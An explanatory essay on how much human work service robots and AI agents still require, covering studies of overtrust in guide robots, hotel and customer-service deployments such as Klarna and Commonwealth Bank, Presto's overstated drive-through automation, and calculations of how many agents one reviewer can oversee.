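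The calculation also depends on whose time the company counts. If strangers free half of the stuck robots, the company pays for only half of the exceptions, and by its own accounts it can tolerate an exception rate of two in three. Part of that is a real saving, because a passer-by can push a robot out of the snow in seconds, while an employee might need 12 minutes to get there. The rest is unpaid work that the company has passed on to the public.

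Exception rates also rise quickly with the number of steps in a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In the delivery example, a robot that is 99% reliable at each step saves work on tasks of up to 40 steps. At 50 steps it fails 39% of the time, and people spend about 5.7 minutes on a job they could have done in 5.

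This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. If the robot detects and corrects nine errors in ten, each step effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the human work on a 50-step task falls to about 1.6 minutes. Unnoticed errors add to the human work because each exception takes longer to fix. If a robot goes wrong at step 3 and nobody finds out until step 50, somebody may have to redo almost the whole task.

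## When did people trust robots too little, and when too much?

Service robots work best when people know when to leave them alone and when to step in, and people often misjudge this. In a staged fire, every participant followed a guide robot, although half of them had just watched it lose its way. Guests and staff in hotels and care homes gave up on robots, but usually after the robots had worked poorly. Much of that distrust was justified, so clear cases of people trusting a robot too little are harder to find than cases of people trusting one too much.

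### Trust, reliance and liking

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) builds on that definition. Trust differs from reliance, which is an action. A nurse may distrust a delivery robot and use it anyway because no porter is free. Trust also differs from liking, since people can be fond of a clumsy robot without letting it carry hot soup.

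Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides, uses the game of falling backwards into someone's arms to show why trust involves risk. Staying upright is worth 6 points whatever the other person does. Leaning back is worth 12 points if they catch you and, on his figures, nothing if they don't. If the chance of a catch is *p*, leaning back pays on average when 12*p* is more than 6, so when *p* is above one half. The same reasoning gives a general rule for relying on a machine:

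p > (value of doing without it − value if it fails) / (value if it succeeds − value if it fails)

Trust is calibrated when a person's estimate of *p* is close to the machine's real success rate, so even a bad robot can have well-calibrated users. Under this rule, the right amount of reliance also depends on the alternative. If staying upright were worth 10 points, leaning back would be the better choice only with a catch rate above 83%. A visitor has good reason to follow a mediocre guide robot when lost in an unfamiliar building, but not when the front door is in sight.

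In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, of what makes people trust robots. Trust had a correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance, 0.11 with the setting and 0.09 with the person's traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even the correlation with performance is modest, since it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). The evidence was also thin, since Robinette and colleagues count just 11 relevant articles. An update that Hancock and others published in 2021 kept the three categories and found further influences in each, so the low figure for personal traits may partly reflect how few studies existed in 2011.

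### One bad guide in a virtual maze

If performance matters most, a visible failure should reduce trust, and in a virtual test it did. Robinette and colleagues asked people recruited online to find the exit of a maze that looked like an office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot either went straight to the exit within 30 seconds, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. They recruited 106 people for one experiment that offered money for speed and 129 for another that simulated an emergency.

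Self-reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and a single mistake discouraged many people from using it. People who reported more trust were also more likely to choose to use the robot, with a correlation of 0.745.

Abandoning the robot after a poor first round was not necessarily a sign of too little trust, because the robot always performed the same way in the second round. Participants who abandoned the robot that stopped in a corner avoided a second dead end. Abandoning the wandering robot is harder to judge, because it did reach the exit and participants might have taken longer on their own.

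People in these tests lost trust quickly once they recognised a failure, but they could be very slow to recognise one. The researchers had to drop four kinds of failure because people in the pilot studies took too long to recognise them or never did. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot bump into a wall repeatedly without understanding that it had failed.

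### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

The next experiment, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), tested 26 people in a real building. They came from Georgia Tech, received $10 each and had no warning of an emergency, according to Wagner's slides. In the procedure described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. It took an efficient route for 13 people. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

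Each participant then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot.

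The team then gave people stronger reasons not to follow the robot, in small extra tests that brought the total to 42 participants. In one test, five people watched the robot break down on the way to the room and a researcher told them it was broken, but all five still followed it, according to Computerworld. In another, the robot pointed six people during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two obeyed, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to fetch them, and two left by the door they had come in through.

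Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* similarly proposes that people in danger may hand responsibility to the machine. That could explain why participants abandoned a faulty robot in the virtual tests but not in the real building.

There are good reasons to be careful with the result. The smoke was in the corridor that participants had come through, so heading for the back exit was sensible whoever suggested it. A robot that got lost on the way to a meeting might still be able to lead people away from a fire. The groups were also small, and 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 75%. According to Wagner, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, so some may have felt safe enough to do what they thought the experimenters wanted. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust,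 because no sensible evacuation route leads there, but only six people were tested that way.

Few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot. They had stopped looking for an alternative, which is a simpler and probably more common kind of overtrust than comparing the two routes and preferring the robot's.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual experiment in which some participants saw a crowd running the opposite way from where the robot was guiding them. Either one robot led participants all the way to the exit, or a series of stationary robots directed them from one to the next.

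| How the robot guided people | Earlier mistake? | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led them all the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| Led them all the way | Yes | 60% | Under 12% |
| Handed them from robot to robot | No | 27% | 2% |
| Handed them from robot to robot | Yes | 19% | 3% |

A mistake alone lowered the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points, and a mistake combined with a crowd lowered it by more than 60. People apparently used the crowd as a second opinion and gave it more weight once they had a reason to doubt the robot. The stationary robots that made no mistake are among the better examples of too little trust. Nearly three-quarters of people ignored them even without a crowd, which would be a serious problem in a fire if the robots knew the better exit.

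Designers of evacuation robots therefore face a conflict. Wagner recommends that such a robot act like an authority, with beacon lights and commanding gestures, because people often assume an alarm is false and stay where they are. But acting like an authority would also make people follow a faulty robot. The 2016 paper concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. Only the second is realistic, and it is close to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

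### Orange juice in the plant

People also trusted robots too much when there was no danger or hurry. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), invited 40 people to an ordinary-looking house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant received them. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

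The robot then made four strange requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the working one but were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the request itself, and differed significantly according to whether the action could be undone.

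In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues then looked at how the 40 participants explained their behaviour. Twenty-six described simply following instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Six expressed regret. Eight said they had complied because it was an experiment, and the true number may be higher, since nobody asked about this directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and some mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

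This objection also applies to the staged fire. Someone who pours juice into a plant in a university's test house may reasonably believe that the university wouldn't let them do real harm. They are then trusting the researchers, with good reason. The problem is hard to avoid because an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with a real hazard, and participants know this.

A 2017 study by Serena Booth and colleagues avoids much of the problem because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. As Wagner summarises it, a robot asked students to let it through a secure door soon after they had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. Of the 15 people who said afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in. The participants could not have been deferring to an experimenter they didn't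 know about, although they may have assumed that some responsible person had sent the robot.

### Liking a robot because it makes mistakes

People sometimes like a robot more when it makes mistakes. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had people answer questions from a small humanoid called NAO and then build things from Lego on its instructions. The robot either worked flawlessly or made programmed mistakes. Participants noticed the mistakes, but they liked the faulty robot significantly better and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. In an earlier experiment by Salem's group, occasional inappropriate gestures made a humanoid seem more human-like and more likeable, even though they made it less predictable.

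Neither result shows that people would rely more on a robot that makes mistakes. Participants lost nothing when the robot made a wrong gesture or gave a muddled Lego instruction, so they had little to trust it with. The effect probably wouldn't hold for a broken lift or a lost suitcase. Mirnig's result is a reason not to use satisfaction ratings to find out whether a robot works, because people may rate an incompetent robot highly if they find it endearing.

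People may also give in to a robot for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. Robohub reports an experiment with BERT2, a humanoid kitchen assistant that dropped an egg and showed regret, which reduced people's dissatisfaction. When the robot later asked whether it had got the job, many hesitated to say no, apparently because they feared upsetting it. One complained of emotional blackmail and another lied to the robot. Counting only the answers would have overestimated how many people wanted it.

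### What hotel guests expected

Hotel guests' reactions are a useful check on laboratory findings because guests pay for the service and have no experimenter to please. In *Exploring the Influence of Culture on Tourist Experiences with Robots*, Choi and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,498 online reviews of nine Henn na hotels, 897 of them in Japanese, written between October 2015 and October 2018. They used software to find which words appeared together and grouped them into topics.

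Robots were a main topic in both sets of reviews. Japanese reviewers used more emotional words, such as "surprised", "delighted" and "fun", while reviewers in other languages wrote more about whether the machines worked. One called them "just a gimmick", because check-in took place on a tablet that failed and a person had to help. Another had the same trouble but wrote that the dinosaurs were amazing and that a member of staff had come promptly.

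Japanese reviewers wrote more warmly about the robots but rated the hotels lower, at 3.79 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.05 for the other reviewers. These scores are weak evidence about the robots, because they also cover the beds, the price and the distance to the station, and reviewers from different countries may grade differently. The hotel's managers, who removed many of the robots, had better evidence in the calls that guests made to staff.

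In May 2018, three weeks after a Henn na hotel opened in Hamamatsucho, central Tokyo, Leung watched visitors in its lobby for two one-hour sessions and saw 24 people in 11 groups. Most smiled when they saw the two android receptionists but kept their distance. One man said "Konnichiwa" ("good afternoon") twice, loudly, and looked disappointed when the android did not reply. Like the receptionists in Sasebo, it could not recognise speech.

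The check-in system couldn't find a booking for a mother and son from Hong Kong, so they called a member of staff, who took their passports and returned five minutes later to ask them to start again. They spent 15 minutes in the lobby, while the other three groups of arriving guests took four or five. The mother had expected "some intelligence" from the robot receptionists and preferred the dinosaur ones at another of the chain's hotels.

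The android that ignored the greeting was working as designed, but its human face had led visitors to expect more. *Robotic Services in the Hotel Industry* (Pronk, Söderberg Granström and Criscione-Naylor, 2023) found the same pattern in earlier studies of the chain. Guests expected empathy from receptionists that looked human, and they were more satisfied with machines that did standard jobs, such as the cloakroom arm. Guests don't expect conversation from a mechanical arm, so they can more easily judge what it can do.

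Leung's study is small, and all its notes come from one observer who could hear little of what people said. But it shows visitors forming expectations from the robots' looks within seconds, before they had any evidence of how the robots performed.

Pronk and colleagues report that guests also raised a concern that the face recognition on the room doors used flat images, so a photograph of a guest might open the guest's door. Guests who enjoyed leaving their key behind had no easy way to check this. The lock seemed trustworthy because it worked smoothly in everyday use, but that use didn't test whether an intruder could get in.

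### The novelty effect and the end of Pepper

The son in Leung's study had told his friends about the robots before he travelled, but by the end of check-in he had taken one selfie and said "I am not excited anymore." Novelty may also exaggerate the results of overtrust experiments. Some of Salem's participants said they would have done anything the robot asked because they were so absorbed in the experience. They might have refused to throw away the letters after a month of living with the robot.

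Pepper, the humanoid robot that the Sakura care home tried, attracted attention more easily than it proved useful. SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, presented it in 2014 as a robot that could read emotions. When consumer sales opened in June 2015, the first 1,000 sold out in a minute. Shops and banks later used it to greet customers. Reuters reported in June 2021 that SoftBank had stopped making Pepper the year before, after producing about 27,000. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that several employers had given up on their Peppers, including a funeral company that had wanted the robot to chant scriptures but worried that it would break down during a ceremony.

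The production figures don't show whether demand fell because the novelty faded or because of the robot's price and limited abilities. But demand was strongest before most buyers had used the machine, which fits a novelty effect. A company that measured its customers' interest in the first month would have learned very little about whether they would renew the lease.

Trust can grow with familiarity. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reviews several studies in which it did. People who met a NAO robot repeatedly came to trust it more even though its error rate stayed the same. Logistics professionals trusted an imperfect AI planning system more over time, as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. Professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot once they had learned its habits. In each case people learned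 where the machine goes wrong, which helps them judge how far to trust it. A short trial gives people no time to learn this, so they can trust the machine too much as easily as too little.

### Did apologies and promises restore trust?

The wrong-drink experiment tested one mistake and one response, but a robot in a real deployment will fail again, and repeated failures make trust much harder to repair. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up about equally effective, and denials were the least effective.

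*When Robots Say No* (2025) raises a possible objection to experiments of this kind: a robot that keeps failing may leave too little time for trust to recover. The objection is fair, but customers of an unreliable robot have the same problem. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a way for robots to detect and repair failures, concludes from such findings that a robot should consider safety, social norms and its history with the person when choosing its response.

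The quotations in the table come from Wagner's slides on guide robots, and the results come from several different experiments.

| Strategy | Example | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | Helped in many studies, and worked better together with an explanation |
| Explanation that blames the robot | "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." | Specific explanations worked better than vague admissions |
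| Explanation that blames something else | "My programmers gave me the wrong map of the office" | The most effective explanation in a navigation task by Bai and Chen |
| Promise | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | Beat a simple explanation in one study, but a broken promise cost more trust than silence in another |

Studies disagree about whether the robot should take the blame for a failure. Bai and Chen's result favours blaming something else, while research that *WSM-Aware HRI* cites favours having the robot apologise and accept responsibility. The tasks and the failures differed, so both could be right. A company should not give a false explanation, even if it would repair trust better than the true one.

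Timing also matters when a robot tries to regain trust after a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. Apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust the robot could all restore trust if the robot gave them when it asked people to follow it again, but not if it gave them straight after the mistake. In Wagner's slides, the measure of trust is about 23% with an early message and 70% with a late one.

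The most detailed recent experiment tested how precisely a robot must identify its own mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Afterwards it either carried on without acknowledging the failure, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or named the fault, apologised and corrected it where it could.

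Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, then changed little. Participants trusted the robot more when it admitted misplacing or dropping a piece than when it ignored the mistake. Trust did not differ significantly between a vague admission and a full explanation, although the robot left the person to fix the mistake. When the robot froze, neither response made a detectable difference, perhaps because it had already started moving again.

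The vague admission is easy to make, since a robot can say that something may be wrong without diagnosing the fault. It also prompts people to look, which is what a passer-by or a remote operator needs. But the participants were mostly students and university staff who spent half an hour with the robot, and the researchers collected ratings and did not measure reliance. The researchers had also warned them that the robot might make minor errors, a warning hotel guests rarely hear.

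A robot's apology can restore too much trust. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time both before and after apologizing, any trust the apology restores beyond that level is overtrust. Explanations carry the same risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a guide robot whose directions differed from the movement of the crowd, which helps only if the robot is right.

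Repairing the fault avoids this difficulty, because trust and ability then rise together. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. A person can repair faults that the robot can't. One of the messages in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) attributes a wrong delivery to a smudged camera and adds that staff have cleaned the lens. If that is true, the customer has a reason to trust the next delivery. But the message also promises that the mistake won't happen again, so the robot will lose more trust than it regained if the lens gets dirty before anyone checks it.

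## How much human work do AI agents need?

Most AI agents that companies ran in 2025 took only a few steps before a person intervened, and people checked most of the results. AI customer service agents do much more alone. At the payments company Klarna, an AI assistant handled about two-thirds of inquiries in both 2024 and 2025. Yet Klarna went back to hiring people, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to replace 45 of its staff. A drive-through ordering system that its maker advertised as automatic relied on workers in the Philippines and India. How much labour an agent saves depends mostly on how long people spend checking its work and finishing what it can't do.

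### A few steps, then a person

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot. The paper counts an agent's work in steps, each roughly one action, such as looking up a record. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

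The teams chose these limits. In 16 of the 20 projects in the interviews, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers always checks the patient's insurance cover, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a closed test environment. Short runs make sense when errors add up, because a person who checks every ten steps will find a mistake before many later steps depend on it.

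People also judge the results. When Pan and colleagues asked how teams evaluate their agents, 74% of respondents said experts, operators or users check the output, and 52% said a second language model grades it. Only 31 people answered, so the true share that relies on people could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader also used people. In two projects, the grader scored its confidence in each answer, and the team sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

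Code is easiest to check because automated tests can run within minutes. The insurance team learns of some mistakes only when a payment fails or a patient has to wait for approval.

Some of the human work happens before an agent does anything. Nearly four in five respondents wrote their agents' instructions by hand or edited a model's draft. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling examples to test their agents. Another team had to keep old language models running because switching to a newer one broke its agent. This work is upkeep, like charging and loading a robot, and a company that counts only the minutes people spend on each output will miss it.

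The survey's respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and teams whose agents had failed were unlikely to answer. The survey also probably understates what agents do alone today, because models have improved a great deal since 2025. But VentureBeat's August 2026 survey suggests that better models don't automatically lead companies to remove the checks.

The survey is less clear about how much work the agents saved. Reducing the hours people spend on tasks was a goal for 72% of respondents, but only 39% compared their agent with whatever it replaced. Interviewed teams said that even agents that took minutes were ten times as fast as people, but that comparison leaves out the time people spend checking the agents, which Pan and colleagues did not measure.

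### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and would improve the year's profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024). Conversations took two minutes on average, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

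Sequoia Capital, a Klarna investor, describes the 700 as contractors in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. Klarna's own workforce shrank separately, from about 5,500 to below 3,000, mostly because the company did not replace people who left, according to Computer Weekly.

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type" workforce. He said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. Klarna had also lost people who knew how the company worked. Klarna maintained that customer satisfaction had not dropped.

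In the month Klarna turned to human staff, a spokesperson said its assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as at its launch. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up 22% from 700, and had saved $60 million. Klarna's active customers grew by 32% in a year, so customer growth alone could explain the increase in the assistant's work, even if it hadn't learned to answer harder questions.

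Klarna still spent $50 million on customer service and operations in that quarter, 19% more than the $42 million it spent a year earlier. But its number of customers grew by 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. The savings are real but modest for an assistant that handles two-thirds of the inquiries, although Customer Experience Dive presents the rise in spending as a reason to doubt them.

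The likely reason is that two-thirds of the chats is much less than two-thirds of the work. Suppose a simple question takes a person 5 minutes and a difficult one 20. If two in every three questions are simple and the assistant answers all of those, it saves 10 minutes out of every 30. People still do two-thirds of the work, all of it on difficult questions. A claim like "the work of 853 staff" is too high if it assumes that a simple chat takes as long as an average one, and Klarna has not explained in detail how it counts.

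Klarna has since given AI more to do. On 17 November 2026, it opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, put a voice bot on its customer inquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. ITPro reports that at the end of July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

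The Finance Sector Union disputed the claim and complained to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Its members reported that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank backed down and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

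The bank's own numbers gave weak support for the cuts. Its contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, according to Microsoft, which built the bank's new service system with it. If the lines are equally busy all week, 2,000 fewer calls a week is a fall of 0.6%, which an ordinary busy week could hide. Shared among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is 44 each, or about one every 50 minutes. Unless the bot also made the remaining calls much shorter, even the drop the bank claimed would not have freed 45 people.

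The reversal saved those jobs, but the bank kept automating. Its system now handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. In May 2026, 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions ended without the customer having to leave the messaging channel. Microsoft counts these as resolved, but does not explain how the bank tells a satisfied customer from one who gave up. The system follows a fixed procedure for matters such as fraud disputes. It passes sensitive conversations to a person, along with a summary, and the bank wants a person involved whenever a customer's words suggest vulnerability.

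Commonwealth Bank also kept cutting jobs, though mostly of other kinds. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 cuts in the year to September. The July and September rounds mostly affected technology staff. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected have moved into other roles there.

It is hard to tell how many of these cuts were related to AI. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports that automation directly affected six positions in one round of about 120 cuts. The union accused the bank of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. The union also estimates that Australian banks have cut more than 10,000 jobs in two years, many because of AI or moves to cheaper countries, but the estimate, reported in The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face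 inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), does not separate the two causes. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee called in the heads of the four biggest banks, partly to ask why they were cutting jobs.

### People came back and the machines stayed

Both companies brought people back for sensitive or complicated questions but kept using the machine for simple, frequent ones. The Henn na Hotel ended up with a similar division of work, keeping its kiosks and luggage arm and letting guests with a problem phone a person.

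HIS had too many robots in its hotel and removed some, whereas Klarna and the bank had cut, or tried to cut, too many people. Cutting too many people is harder to correct. A hotel can put away a robot doll in an afternoon, but an employee who knows how to sort out an unusual refund takes that knowledge with them when they leave. Commonwealth Bank caught its mistake within weeks, while the people still worked there and could carry on.

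AI can also help customer service staff work faster. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Now they type a request and the software does the clicking. Handling time per case fell by 64%, so one person can get through about 2.8 times as many cases (1/0.36). Shoppers at two L'Oréal brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can also use the AI tools to track orders and get answers.

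These cases are well known partly because they involved a reversal or a striking number, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies reverse a decision to use AI. Employment across the industry is a better guide to that.

### Fewer call-centre jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Headcount was lower than a year earlier at the end of only eight of the 70 quarters examined since 2009, and those were the eight most recent. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

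This decline in employment is the strongest evidence here that AI is replacing people, because two years of decline after a decade of growth probably isn't chance. The drop is also larger than 5.3% when compared with where employment would be if it had kept growing. Still, the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the drop, which is much smaller than Klarna's two-thirds figure would suggest. Most companies have presumably automated less than Klarna, and the questions left for people take longer to answer.

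Demand may also be growing. If AI makes each call cheaper, companies may offer more help by phone and customers may ask for it more often. Economists discussing the Philippines often cite the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Another explanation is that AI makes foreign workers easier to hire. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The magazine compares this with an earlier AI feature that translated listings on eBay and raised exports by 17.5%. If so, AI could reduce call-centre work worldwide and still increase it in Manila, as companies move jobs out of rich countries.

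The Philippine numbers fit that account but may not show that call-centre jobs are growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and had revenues of $40 billion. The industry's trade association says it added about 60,000 workers that year, growth of roughly 3%. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, and describes these as call-centre jobs. But the 1.9 million in The Straits Times includes information technology and other office work, so the 2 million probably does too. If so, the number of Filipinos who answer phones could be flat or falling while the industry grows.

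The Straits Times also reports a shortage of entry-level openings. New staff learn the job on simple calls, which are the first calls that companies hand to AI. Bainbridge reported the same worry about automated factories.

### Who took the order at the drive-through?

Some services needed far more human work than their makers disclosed. Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five official filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the system eliminated "human order taking". In January 2025 the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found these statements false. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not fine it.

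The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the first version of Presto's own system. For every order, software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker typed the order into the restaurant's system, and software then read a confirmation aloud. In a newer version that Presto began testing in June 2023, software could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70%.

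Presto reported that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The rate counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the workers abroad. In January 2023, an executive warned colleagues that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". After the SEC began to investigate, Presto disclosed that the average rate was 85% even by its own definition, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

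The narrow definition makes some sense for a restaurant manager. If the restaurant's own staff stepped in on only 15% of orders, they could spend the rest of the time cooking, wherever the typist was. Total labour may also have fallen, because one remote worker could serve whichever restaurant had a customer waiting, but the order does not give the hours worked. An investor needs the number that includes remote workers, because a company that pays a person for every order will not see its cost per order fall much as it adds restaurants. That fall in costs is the main reason to value a software company more highly than a call centre.

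FamilyMart, by contrast, knew about the people in Manila behind its shelf-stocking robots. Presto Voice had a similar arrangement, and the harm came from describing it falsely. Presto's business survived, and a week before the order, Presto Automation (2025) announced a sale to new owners, who put in $18 million of new capital and planned to keep selling voice ordering.

Amazon disputes a similar account of Just Walk Out, its system of cameras and sensors that lets shoppers leave without going to a till. The news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system and that in 2022 they had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon said in 2024 that the workers mainly labelled video to train the software and checked only a small minority of purchases the software could not settle.

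Both sides agree that people in India watched the video, but they disagree about why. Labelling video to train software is an investment, and the company can do less of it as the software improves, whereas reviewing sales is a running cost that grows with every shopper. Only Amazon's records could show how the workers' hours were split between the two.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

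The break-even calculation for delivery robots also applies to customer service. Suppose a person takes 11 minutes to deal with a customer, as at Klarna before the assistant, and an agent hands 15.4% of customers to a person, the share of messaging interactions that Commonwealth Bank's system did not resolve. If each of those customers takes a person 20 minutes, because the agent hands over the harder cases, the human work averages 0.154 × 20 = 3.1 minutes per customer, a saving of nearly three-quarters.

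If somebody also reads every conversation afterwards, which takes 2 minutes, the human work rises to 5.1 minutes, still less than half of 11. Checking would have to take almost 8 minutes per conversation to cancel out the time the agent saves. The 15.4% and the 11 minutes come from different companies and the other times are guesses, so the result is only a rough guide. But it suggests that in customer service a company can check much of the agent's work and still save time.

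The same agent looks much worse when measured by fan-out. If its conversations last 2 minutes and it hands 15.4% of them to a person, it works alone for about 13 minutes (2/0.154) before it needs that person for 20 minutes. One person can therefore keep only 13/20 + 1 = 1.65 such agents busy. Even so, that person gets through about 19 customers an hour, compared with five to six without the agents.

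The number of robots one person can run, called the fan-out, is a fair measure of the labour that delivery robots save, because they move at about walking pace. A software agent works faster and so needs help again sooner, which lowers the fan-out without making the person less productive. Finished tasks per hour of human time is a better measure for agents. A claim that one employee "manages 20 agents" means little without that figure, because the agents may spend most of the day waiting.

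A person often has to review everything a coding agent produces. Suppose a task would take a developer eight hours by hand, and a developer must read each result before anyone uses it.

| Time to review one task | Agents one person can keep busy, if the agent takes an hour per task | The same, if the agent takes half an hour | Tasks finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 3 | 32 |
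| 1 hour | 2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 1.25 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1 |

The last column is the same whether the agent takes an hour or half an hour, because the developer already has no spare time. When people must check every output, faster agents or more agents just lengthen the review queue, so only quicker reviews help. In the bottom row, reading the code takes as long as writing it, so the agents save no work.

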